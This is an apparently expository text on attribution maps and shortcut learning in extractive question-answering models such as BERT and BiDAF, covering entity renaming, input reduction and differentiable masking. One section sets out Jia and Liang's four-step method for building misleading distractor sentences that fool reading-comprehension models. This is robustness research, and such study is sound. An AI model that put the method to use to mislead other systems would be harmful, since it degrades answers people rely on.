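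The two models are much easier to tell apart when the passage contains a second date. Lai and colleagues used this idea to build 7,072 pairs of examples from SQuAD questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where". They reworded each question by machine-translating it through German and Chinese and back into English, and kept it only if at most a quarter of its content words also appeared in the answer sentence. The hard version of each pair has the full passage. For the easy version, they kept the answer sentence but deleted any other sentence containing a name or date of the same type as the answer.

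They then trained BERT and the older network BiDAF on mixtures with 0% to 90% easy questions. They measured F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted span overlaps the right answer. On the hard questions, BiDAF scored 69% after training with no easy questions and 55% after training on the mixture with 90%. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it no longer connected "graduate" with the master's degree and used only the word "when". BERT scored higher overall but also got worse on hard questions as the share of easy ones increased.

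A performance gap between the easy and hard versions would be weak evidence by itself, because anyone finds a question easier when the passage has only one possible answer. The drop in performance on the same hard questions is better evidence, though part of it may occur because a training set with more easy questions has fewer hard ones to learn from.

### Choosing the candidate near repeated question words

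Another shortcut is to find where the passage repeats words from the question and take the nearest candidate of the right type. In the Broncos passage, the place name that follows "Broncos" is the right answer, Stanford University. But the exact word "practice" occurs only in the Panthers' sentence, right after "San Jose State", so a model that matched on it would answer wrongly.

Jia and Liang (2017) tested for this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. According to the passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in that game at age 38. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end, an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

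They made these sentences in four steps:

1. They changed the question so that the new sentence could not answer the original. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. They took a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case it was "Central Park".
3. They combined the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
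4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer.

This gave up to five sentences per question, and Jia and Liang kept the one that lowered the model's score most. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When four of these models got questions wrong that they had originally answered correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

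People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but taking the worst of five attempts also counts ordinary human mistakes. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 46.9.

The added sentences contain both a candidate of the right type and words from the question, so the main result doesn't show which of these caused the models' errors. Some details suggest that word overlap contributed. When the BiDAF models withstood the attack, the question shared a run of four words with the original passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when they failed. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment Jia and Liang searched for harmful strings of ten common English words, without deliberately including any from the question,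 and average F1 for the four models still dropped from 75.7 to 46.1.

Training on the misleading sentences helped less than it first seemed. A retrained BiDAF model scored 70.4 under the original attack, up from 34.8. But when Jia and Liang put the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake names.

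A model's reliance on word overlap is hard to spot on an attribution map because the highlighted words can be the right ones. In the quarterback question, "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" identify Elway, and a careful reader would mark them too. The map does not show that the model would also accept "37" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" in their place.

### Answering half of a two-step question

HotpotQA questions are meant to require facts from two paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an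 animal, so a model can go straight to that paragraph and look for a former name.

A faithful map of this shortcut would highlight "pygmy chimpanzee" and perhaps "formerly", but nothing in the paragraph about the reserve. Someone comparing the map with the supporting facts that crowdworkers marked would count that omission as an error in the map, when in fact the model failed to use the paragraph.

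To find out how many questions allow such a shortcut, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that can't combine paragraphs. It reads the question with one paragraph at a time, estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer, and returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.08 F1. The best system in their March 2019 comparison scored 69.76, but on a different set of questions. When they cut each question to five words starting at the question word, so that the bonobo question would become "What is the former name", their model's score fell only to 52.13.

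Min and colleagues then checked 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both steps. In another 35, the distracting paragraphs were too weak, mostly because they contained no other entity of the right type. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and 8 were not really two-step questions. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Yang and colleagues, who created HotpotQA, had also classified 100 examples and concluded that most need at least one supporting fact from each paragraph. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning the questions call for, while Min and colleagues also asked whether the other paragraphs let someone skip a step. People can skip a step too. On 200 bridge questions, they scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 with one of the two necessary paragraphs hidden.

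These results show that a model can use the shortcut, but not that an ordinary BERT does. The single-paragraph model had to rely on it, whereas a model given both paragraphs might use both.

Better distractors are an obvious remedy. Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their model wrongly predicted would contain the answer. The model's score fell to 46.84, and to 40.73 when the new paragraphs also had to be about the right type of entity. Retraining on such paragraphs brought the scores back up to 60.10 and 58.42, respectively. *MuSiQue* (2021), a later dataset, instead joins single-step questions into longer ones, where the answer to one question is a name mentioned in the next, and selects combinations that require connected reasoning.

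### Why training favours shortcuts

Models seem to learn shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn. When Lai and colleagues trained BERT only on the easy questions about answer types, it reached an F1 score of 90% on them after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions. They also blocked parts of BERT's last layer to imitate a smaller model. BERT reached 91% on the easy questions with 96 of the layer's units, but needed 384 for the hard ones.

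Lai and colleagues suggest that a model learns shortcuts first because they are easiest to learn. Once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few remaining errors do little to make the model learn a better method. Their training curves fit this explanation. Performance rose first on easy questions, which a shortcut can answer. When 90% of the training questions were easy, the gap between easy and harder questions then mostly stayed wide.

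Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts directly:

- **Position:** the answer is in the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- **Type matching:** the answer is the only named entity of its type in the passage.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions where only one did. Both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence. Both also did better when word matching or type matching worked than when no shortcut did, which suggests they had learned a mixture of the three.

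BERT no longer favored answers in the first sentence when counterexamples made up 70% of a training set of 5,000 SQuAD questions. It did equally well wherever the answer was. For word matching and type matching, a performance gap remained at almost every proportion of counterexamples. Some of that gap may exist because the counterexamples are harder, since finding the right date is harder in a passage with several dates than in a passage with one. *Look to the Right* (2022) reports that models can also learn to rely on the relative position of the answer when the training data is biased.

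Position shortcuts are a particular problem for attribution maps because the maps can only highlight words. In BERT, each token's embedding includes its position, so a method that attributes the prediction to these embeddings credits the word with the effect of its position. If a model tends to select names in the first sentence, the map highlights the name as if the name itself had mattered.

### Renaming the entities

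A name may also be highlighted because the model has learned something about that particular name. Replacing it with another name tests this. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) used the same idea before BERT, replacing all the entities in a collection of news articles with abstract markers and shuffling the markers every time an example was loaded. Otherwise, a model could have predicted that the missing word after "cure" was "cancer" just because the Daily Mail writes so often about curing cancer.

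Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed only the name in the answer, replacing it wherever it occurred in the passage and question. The new names came from other answers in the test set, from databases of real names, or from randomly generated strings of letters. The table gives BERT's exact-match scores (%) on questions whose answers contain the name of a person, organisation or place.

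| Name used | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From another answer | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From a database | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

Replacing names in SQuAD with random letters lowers BERT's exact match by only 4.3 points, so the surrounding text must usually be enough to locate the answer. If a SQuAD map highlights "Stanford University", the reason is therefore unlikely to be something BERT learned about Stanford in particular.

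SearchQA and TriviaQA pair questions with web text that contains the answer, but their creators did not check that the text supports it. Yan and colleagues suspect that models trained on such data rely on what they associate with a name, such as by choosing the thriller writer Jack Higgins whenever a question asks for an author and the passage mentions him. A highlighted name on a TriviaQA map could therefore accurately reflect a shortcut the model uses. BERT's errors on SearchQA fit this suspicion. The share in which its chosen span had no word in common with the right answer rose from 46.3% to 67.2% with database names.

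A model can pass a renaming test and still use the other shortcuts, type matching and word matching. If "Stanford University" becomes "Boston University", the answer is still a place, which fits a "where" question, and it is still next to "practiced", so both shortcuts work as well as before.

The choice of new names also affects performance. Yan and colleagues found that renaming places lowered BERT's score the most, by 36.3 points on TriviaQA. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, substituted African names in a SQuAD-style test and found that names of people were the hardest for models and that larger models were more robust than smaller ones.

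### Using attribution to find ignored question words

The evidence so far comes from changing the data and observing how the answers change, without attribution maps. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* began by using attribution to look for weaknesses. It applied integrated gradients to QANet, a network that preceded BERT, and studied which question words mattered when Jia and Liang's sentences fooled the model.

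One question asked whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV. QANet's map gave "Super" little attribution, and adding a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. For a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, "Australia" received high attribution. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer, but adding a version that kept "Australia" did.

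The researchers then checked 1,000 attacks on questions that QANet had originally answered correctly. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the added sentence contained every noun and adjective with high attribution, and 37% of the time when it lacked at least one. The paper's introduction describes attacks as 50% more likely to succeed in the first case, although these figures give about 62%.

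This is the best evidence here that attribution can find shortcuts. The map identified a word that the model was ignoring, and an edit to the text confirmed it. The empty-question baseline probably helped, because it divided all the attribution among the question's words. For the same reason, these maps can't show whether a name in the passage was a shortcut or a competing answer.

The comparison between 37% and 60% has a weakness, though, because a sentence that keeps the important nouns will usually share more words with the question, and that overlap alone could make it more effective. A fairer test would keep the same number of low-attribution words instead and see whether the attack works just as well. The paper does rewrite five failed attacks so that they succeed, but in three of them, including the one about Australia, the new sentence also moves to the front of the passage.

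### Numbers in "how many" questions

The clearest report of attribution maps highlighting rival candidate answers concerns numbers. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* examined 799 "how many" and "how much" questions from SQuAD. For each layer, it divided the count of numbers among the five highest-scoring words by the count of numbers in the passage. This ratio rose from 5.6% in layer 0 to 17.7% in layer 10, then fell to 15.5% in layer 11. On DuoRC, it rose from 12.9% to 22.6%.

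BERT still gave exactly the right answer to 87.35% of these SQuAD questions. The researchers call the other numbers confusing words and find it surprising that BERT answers so well even though it focuses on them in its later layers. In their example, "How many appearances have the Broncos made in the super bowl?", the later layers gave high scores to the answer, "eight", but also to the unrelated words "four" and "second".

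The ratio is weaker evidence than the example, because the paper doesn't say whether the ratio excludes the answer's own number. If a passage has six numbers and only the answer reaches the top five, the ratio is already about 17%. Some of the rise could come from the answer becoming brighter, as it does in the later layers on other questions.

Even where "four" really is bright, BERT may only have compared it with "eight". The target in this study was the answer's probability, which depends on every candidate's score. If the answer A has start score s<sub>A</sub> and probability P<sub>A</sub>, and a rival B has s<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>B</sub>, the gradients are

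$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial s_A}=P_A(1-P_A)\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial s_B}=-P_A P_B$$

Suppose "eight" has a probability of 0.9 and "four" has the remaining 0.1. The gradient of the probability of "eight" is then 0.09 with respect to its own score and −0.09 with respect to the score of "four". These gradients differ only in sign, which the study's norms discard. A word with almost no chance of being the answer has a gradient near zero, so it is barely highlighted.

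BERT was usually confident on these questions, so a rival answer may have ended up with little probability. Integrated gradients can still highlight it, because the path from the baseline may include points where the candidates' scores are close. Comparison between candidates could also explain why rivals become brighter in later layers, since the attribution for a rival's score concentrates at its own position there, as it does for the answer.

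van Aken and colleagues found some independent support for the idea that BERT compares candidates. They projected the vectors inside BERT onto two dimensions and saw that the last layers separate the correct answer, "and sometimes other possible candidates", from the rest of the text. They did not use attribution, so the choice of target and the lost signs can't explain this pattern. It is an observation from individual examples, however, and it does not show what BERT does with the candidates once it has separated them.

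In the "how many" study, a similar projection kept "eight" and "four" close together in all twelve layers, and the researchers couldn't find the layer where BERT distinguished them. The projection may have hidden the difference, because the start score depends on a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. Two vectors can differ enough in that direction to get different scores while appearing close together on a two-dimensional plot.

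The high accuracy shows that the other numbers rarely led BERT to a wrong answer, but not how BERT avoided them. In the Super Bowl example, the passage contains "made eight appearances in the super bowl", which nearly repeats the question, so BERT could pick "eight" over "four" by matching words alone.

We could learn more by removing "four" from the passage and running BERT again. If the probability of "eight" rose, "four" was probably a competing answer. If it fell, BERT was using "four" to support its answer, perhaps through a shortcut. If it stayed the same, BERT did not need "four" for this answer, no matter how strongly the map highlighted it.

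## Finding the needed words by removing the others

Removing "four" and running BERT again tests a single word. Erasure can also be a search that removes as many words as possible without changing the answer, on the assumption that the model needed the words that remain. On extractive questions, this search tends to give a trivial result, because the answer's own words can be enough to produce the answer. Differentiable masking, which De Cao and colleagues tried on the Broncos passage, is an attempt to avoid this.

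### The smallest input that keeps the answer

Let z<sub>i</sub> be 1 if word i stays and 0 if a blank replaces it. The search then solves

$$\min_{z\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f(\hat{x})=f(x)$$

where f(x) is the model's answer to the full input and f(x̂) is its answer to the input with blanks. An input of 100 words allows about 10<sup>30</sup> selections, so researchers usually approximate the search. The cheapest approximation, leave-one-out, removes each word separately and records how far the model's confidence falls. It misses words that can stand in for each other, because removing either one changes nothing while the other is still there.

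In the constructed example with two candidates and one cue, candidates A and B score 3 points each, and the cue adds 2 to A. If only A is left, it scores 3 against 0 and the model still picks it. An exact search would therefore find that the smallest sufficient input is the answer alone. The cue is needed only to break the tie with B, and the search can delete B. If B had to stay, the search would have to keep the cue too.

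De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search on the Broncos passage, which essentially kept the answer and discarded everything else, including the question. BERT does pick "Stanford University" when it is the only text left, but this doesn't show how BERT chose it from among four places.

### Words the model used but could do without

De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. A word can be unnecessary for the final answer even though the model used it, and the search can identify the word as unnecessary only because the answer is already known.

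They demonstrate the bias with a counting task. A small network reads up to ten digits and predicts whether one digit occurs more often than another, for example whether there are more 8s than 1s. It is right more than 99% of the time, so it must use both digits. Yet when there are more 8s than 1s, an exact search keeps a single 8 and removes everything else, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer as the full sequence.

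The search result is correct as a sufficient set, because one 8 is enough, but it would be wrong to read it as a list of the digits the network used.

### Removing words from the question only

Removing words only from the question leaves all the candidate answers in the passage, so the model still has to choose between them instead of selecting the only one left. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the question word with the lowest importance, estimated from the gradient, for as long as the model selected exactly the same span.

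The model was DrQA, a question-answering network older than BERT. The SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.72 F1, compared with 80.58 for people who saw the originals. Crowdworkers preferred these shortened questions to randomly shortened ones only 53.70% of the time.

In the paper's Broncos example, the first word deleted from the question is "Broncos". DrQA gave the start and end of "Stanford University" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 before that deletion and 0.92 and 0.88 after it. Four deletions later, the question was "Where did practice Super?" and the probabilities were 0.93 and 0.90. They fell to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" was deleted too, although the answer stayed the same. That drop fits the answer-type shortcut. The short question still contains "did" and "practice", which match "practiced at" better than "practice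 facility", so it may not be quite as meaningless as it looks.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model. A leave-one-out map would barely highlight "Broncos", and they consider that correct, since DrQA gave the word little weight. Hindsight bias makes this less certain. The deletions show that DrQA did not need "Broncos", but it might still respond to the name when it is there. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help to test this. If the answer changed to San Jose State, DrQA was using the name.

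They also found that the importance of a word can change abruptly as others are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A single map shows only the first of these steps, so readers can't tell from it that the ranking is fragile.

BERT behaves much the same way. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, cut SQuAD questions from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 without changing BERT's prediction. In 85% of cases, BERT was more confident with the short question than with the original. They left the passage intact because, as the constructed example suggests, editing it can make the question impossible or trivial to answer.

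They also report that the most common result on SQuAD was an empty question, in 40% of cases. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because a model with no question gives only one answer for each passage, and SQuAD passages usually come with several questions that have different answers.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Feng and colleagues attribute the short questions mainly to overconfidence, because the model was never trained to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained DrQA to be uncertain on shortened questions, the average length rose to 4.97 words and human F1 on them to 51.61, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Longpre and colleagues note that BERT's confidence is generally better calibrated than that of older networks, yet its questions can be shortened just as far. The short questions also work for models trained on other datasets, closing 46.6% of the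 gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Penalising confidence on them lowered F1 on unfamiliar datasets by 2.7 points on average.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that the leftover words may carry a useful signal that people can't recognise. If so, a map that highlights "did" could be faithful even though it looks strange.

### How differentiable masking decides what to drop

Differentiable masking also removes as many words as it can, but a small classifier at each layer of BERT predicts which words can go using only what BERT has computed up to that layer. If the vectors at layer 5 don't yet indicate which university is the answer, the classifier there can't safely remove the other university.

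De Cao and colleagues describe the procedure in these steps:

1. BERT processes the full input, and the method stores the vectors from every layer.
2. At layer k, the classifier takes the embedding of word i and its vector at that layer, and outputs a vote v<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> to keep the word (1) or drop it (0).
3. The method multiplies the votes up to the chosen layer ℓ. A single vote of 0 is enough to remove the word:

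$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)}$$

4. It replaces each removed word's embedding x<sub>i</sub> with a baseline vector b, which it learns together with the classifiers:

$$\hat{x}_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

5. BERT processes the masked input from the beginning, and the method compares the new output ŷ with the original output y.

BERT itself stays fixed. Training changes only the classifiers' parameters, φ, and the vector b. The aim is to keep as few words as possible across the whole dataset D while the output stays close to the original:

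$$\min_{\phi,b}\ \sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}_0(\phi,b\,|\,x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_\star[y\,\|\,\hat{y}]\le m\ \text{ for every } x\in D$$

L<sub>0</sub> is the number of words whose z<sub>i</sub> is not zero, D<sub>⋆</sub> measures the distance between the two outputs, and m is the largest distance allowed. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a limit of 1. This limit is fairly loose, because if BERT was certain of its answer, the answer's probability can still fall to about 37%.

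Neural networks can't easily satisfy a hard constraint on every example, so the method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\phi,b}\ \sum_{x\in D}\Big(\mathcal{L}_0(\phi,b\,|\,x)+\lambda\big(D_\star[y\,\|\,\hat{y}]-m\big)\Big)$$

λ rises when masking changes the output too much, so the classifiers must keep more words, and falls when the change is well within the limit, so they can remove more.

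Gradient descent can't work with yes-or-no votes, because a tiny change in the classifier's parameters usually leaves the vote and the word count unchanged, which gives it no gradient to follow. De Cao and colleagues therefore make the votes random. For each word, they draw a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that the classifier controls, stretch the range to run from −0.2 to 1, and set negative values to zero. The resulting gate follows a version of the hard concrete distribution. It can be exactly zero, which removes the word completely, while the classifier still receives a gradient through the other values. A word's score on the map is the probability that its gate is not zero.

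The classifiers are trained on the whole dataset rather than on one passage. De Cao and colleagues call this amortisation and show that the method needs it. When they fitted the masks to a single example, in a BERT model for classifying sentiment, the method masked every hidden vector in every layer and still preserved the output, because the learned baseline b had come to encode that output. Sharing b across thousands of examples with different answers largely prevents this.

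### Two methods that use noise

De Cao and colleagues compare their method with two that add noise to words instead of deleting them. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed the first for image classifiers. At a chosen layer it mixes each part R of the network's activity with random noise ε that has the same mean and variance:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

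It then looks for the values of λ that let through as little information as possible while keeping the target probable. (This λ is a mixing weight, not the multiplier above.) An image region's score is the number of bits of information it still transmits.

The search for λ usually ends with the target's probability close to 1, which Schulz and colleagues take as a sign that it removed only evidence against the target. On the Broncos passage, that evidence would include the rival places. Noise over "San Jose State" makes "Stanford University" more probable, and once the rivals are gone, the network no longer needs the cue to pick the answer. Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the network doesn't need a region with zero bits, but they are describing hindsight bias when they concede that the region's information "might still be used when no noise is added".

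The second method comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. It asks how much noise each word can take before a chosen hidden state s changes. It gives word i noise of size σ<sub>i</sub> and minimises

$$L(\sigma)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma_i+\frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|\Phi(\tilde{x})-s\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}$$

where x̃ is the noisy input, Φ(x̃) is the hidden state it produces, K is the length of an embedding, and σ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the hidden state. The first term rewards noise, and the second penalises any change to s. A word that tolerates a lot of noise has left little trace in s.

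Guan and colleagues say that this differs from a word's contribution to the output. When they call their explanations faithful, they mean faithful to what a hidden state retains. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) adds that the measure doesn't show which class a word supports or capture relations between words.

### The score on the counting task

The counting task allows a numerical comparison because De Cao and colleagues could work out how the small network solves it. Its first layer combines each digit with the question, and the resulting vectors separate cleanly into those for digits that matter and those for digits that don't. A second layer then reads these vectors in order. Since the network is almost always right, they reason that the second layer counts, and that every vector for either of the two digits should get equal credit. The table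 gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between this standard and each method's scores.

| Method | Divergence from the right attribution |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Differentiable masking | 0.00 |

If three digits should share the credit equally and a method gives it all to one, the divergence is 0.32, out of a maximum of 0.69.

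The result shows that erasure and both noise methods can miss vectors the network relied on. It is weaker evidence for differentiable masking, because the task suits that method so well. After the first layer, the vector for an 8 contains only that digit and the question. The classifier therefore has no information about how many other 8s there are and has to treat them all alike. It also can't drop all the 8s or all the 1s, because the network would then miscount, so nearly the only solution left is to give both digits equal credit.

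BERT lacks this protection because, by the upper layers, the vector at "Stanford" contains information from the whole passage and probably encodes whether Stanford is the answer.

### Six maps of the Broncos passage

De Cao and colleagues drew six maps of BERT's answer to the Broncos question, using their own implementations of the rival methods. Their figure's caption mixes up some of the letters, so this table follows the labels on the maps.

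| Method | What the map marks |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No clear pattern |
| Schulz and colleagues | Mostly the answer, and words that indicate the question type |
| Guan and colleagues | Mostly the answer, and words that indicate the question type |
| Exact erasure | Essentially only the answer |
| Differentiable masking | The question, "practice" in both sentences, and the named entities that could be the answer |
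| Differentiable masking fitted to this example alone | Much the same as exact erasure |

They call the maps from the two noise methods misleading and unfaithful because these put most of the credit on the answer. That alone can't prove the maps unfaithful, since the answer's words do contribute to their own score. A better argument is that both methods fit their noise to one example with the prediction already fixed, so they can discard any words the prediction turned out not to depend on. The last row supports this, because differentiable masking produces the same kind of map as erasure when it is fitted to a single example. Its usual maps therefore differ from erasure's because of training across examples, not because of the gates.

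The differentiable-masking map is more informative than the others because it includes the rival candidates and the verb that helps distinguish them. But a word can stay on this map either because BERT needs it or because the classifier does not yet have enough information to rule it out. In the counting task, the classifier on the embeddings kept every digit, including those the network did not use later, because the embeddings did not show which digits the question was about.

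The Broncos map averages over layers, so it combines the two. The classifiers take 13 to 16 layers to discard "Santa Clara Marriott". If every earlier layer keeps the name with certainty, its average score is between about 0.5 and 0.65, which gives it a fairly strong colour even though BERT can eventually do without it. The scores are also unsigned, so they can't distinguish a rival from a name that a shortcut relied on.

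De Cao and colleagues add that the most important spans are the question and the answer. The answer therefore stands out even on their map, and the improvement is in how much else is visible.

### Which words last until the upper layers

De Cao and colleagues also ran the method with the 24-layer BERT on the 10,387 SQuAD validation questions that were short enough. On average, the classifiers dropped conjunctions at the embeddings and prepositions after the first layer. Proper nouns usually lasted beyond layer 14 and punctuation beyond layer 17. Words in the question lasted longer than words in the passage.

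In the upper layers, the method masked more than 95% of the tokens, and BERT still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. The few remaining tokens were therefore nearly always sufficient, as erasure requires, but this doesn't show that BERT had stopped using the others.

Their explanation for why prepositions are removed early illustrates the same point. BERT learned to fill in missing words during pre-training, so it can probably guess a missing "at". But even if BERT can reconstruct a word, it may still use that word when it is present. This method has less hindsight bias than exact search, but it still has some.

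According to De Cao and colleagues, nouns and proper nouns last longer because they make up 84% of SQuAD answers. This suggests another possible explanation for highlighted names. A classifier that cannot predict which name will be the answer may keep all of them, even on a question where BERT never treated most of them as likely answers. De Cao and colleagues say punctuation is kept because it marks where sentences end, which helps locate an answer.

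When BERT answered wrongly, the classifiers kept the words of the right answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT was still considering that answer. To support this, we would need to know how often the classifiers keep other names of the same type. If they kept those about 60% of the time too, the figure would not be evidence that BERT was considering the right answer in particular.

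A second version of the method masks BERT's intermediate vectors instead of its input words, to find where the network stores the information it needs. After layer 9, it could mask more than half of these vectors. It had to keep the vectors at the separator tokens, which mark the ends of the question and the passage, in every layer except the last. A map of input words can't show that the network stores information there, because separators have no content of their own.

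With either version, a classifier that succeeds at layer 14 shows that the vectors there contain enough information to discard a word. BERT may not use that information at layer 14, or at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that BERT rejects the Santa Clara Marriott at layer 14.

### Can a trained mask be trusted?

Training can introduce errors into a mask. De Cao and colleagues partly checked for this on sentiment classification. When they fitted masks separately to each sentence, the masks matched those from an exact search with an F1 of 81% and were optimal for 33% of sentences. When they trained a classifier to predict masks across examples, five runs with different seeds gave similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the input words. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, but the mask classifier could still keep too many words in every run.

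A mask can also keep too little. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. In one experiment, the selector passed on a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor classified the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel doesn't show enough of a digit to identify it. The selector had already classified the digit and used the pixel's position to encode the answer.

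They also prove that such a pair of networks will omit features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is a blood test that tells a doctor which scan to look at. The selector can use the test to choose the right scan, then pass on only that scan.

"Practiced" has a similar role in the Broncos passage because it helps determine which place is the answer. Differentiable masking leaves BERT unchanged, so BERT can't learn a code from the mask, and the proof doesn't apply directly. But in extractive question answering, the mask can give away the answer without a code. Once a classifier in the upper layers has enough information to identify the answer, it can keep "Stanford University" and drop the rest, and an unchanged BERT will select the only place left unmasked. The objective doesn't prevent this. In practice, the limit is how much information the classifiers can extract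 from each vector, so the lower and middle layers are the more useful part of the method's output.

Another difficulty is that the masked inputs look like nothing BERT saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that a model's behaviour on such inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights, whereas readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. A passage with 95% of its tokens replaced by a learned vector is an extreme case, and that vector was trained to keep BERT's output stable.

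Their remedy is to also train the model on inputs with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text-classification datasets. The remedy would be harder to apply to extractive question answering, because removing most of a passage usually removes the answer too, and then the original label no longer makes sense.

Hase and colleagues also compared ways of finding a small set of words that keeps a classifier confident. Only one, a parallel search they designed, consistently beat random search. On extractive questions, a better search wouldn't solve the main problem because it would only find the answer span more reliably.

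Later mask-learning work masks the network's internal parts instead of input words, and changes what replaces the removed parts. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses a variant called DiffMask+ to find the components of a language model that matter for gender bias. It tests the mask by checking whether the masked model behaves as though it had received a counterfactual input.

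*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) groups differentiable masking with methods it describes as compute-intensive and unstable to train, partly because the penalty on the number of kept parts needs careful tuning. Its own method drops the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a random budget, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and replaces the rest with values from a counterfactual input. This produces a ranking that works for every budget. On a public benchmark for locating the important components of language models, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry.

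Replacing components with values from a counterfactual input could also avoid the trivial answer. Suppose the counterfactual passage swaps "Panthers" and "Broncos", so that the right answer becomes San Jose State. Both passages contain all four places, so no replacement can remove the rival answers. To keep the answer "Stanford University", the method would have to preserve whatever connects the Broncos to it. However, Arora and colleagues score components such as attention heads and neurons. Their ranking would show where in the network this connection is, but someone would still have to trace it back to words in the passage.

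## What readers infer from a highlighted answer

An attribution map can accurately show how a score was made up and still leave its reader with a false belief about the model. In the constructed example with two candidates and one cue, the answer received 4 of the 5 points in its own score and the cue received 1. The map shows this only as a dark "Stanford University" near a pale "practiced", so readers have to decide what the difference means.

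### Highlights as claims about change

People often take a high score to mean that changing the word would change the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring word would. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) describe this reading in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* and add that many attribution methods measure something weaker.

Readers may infer that the more strongly a word is highlighted, the more the answer depends on it. This is true of the answer's own words, but readers learn almost nothing from it about how the model chose them. If someone replaces "Stanford University" with "Boston University", a model that still picks the same place in the text will answer "Boston University", whether it found that place by reasoning or by luck. The inference can be false for the cue. In the constructed example, the cue is highlighted only a quarter as strongly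 as the answer, so a reader would expect removing it to change little, but it is the only reason the model prefers the answer to its rival.

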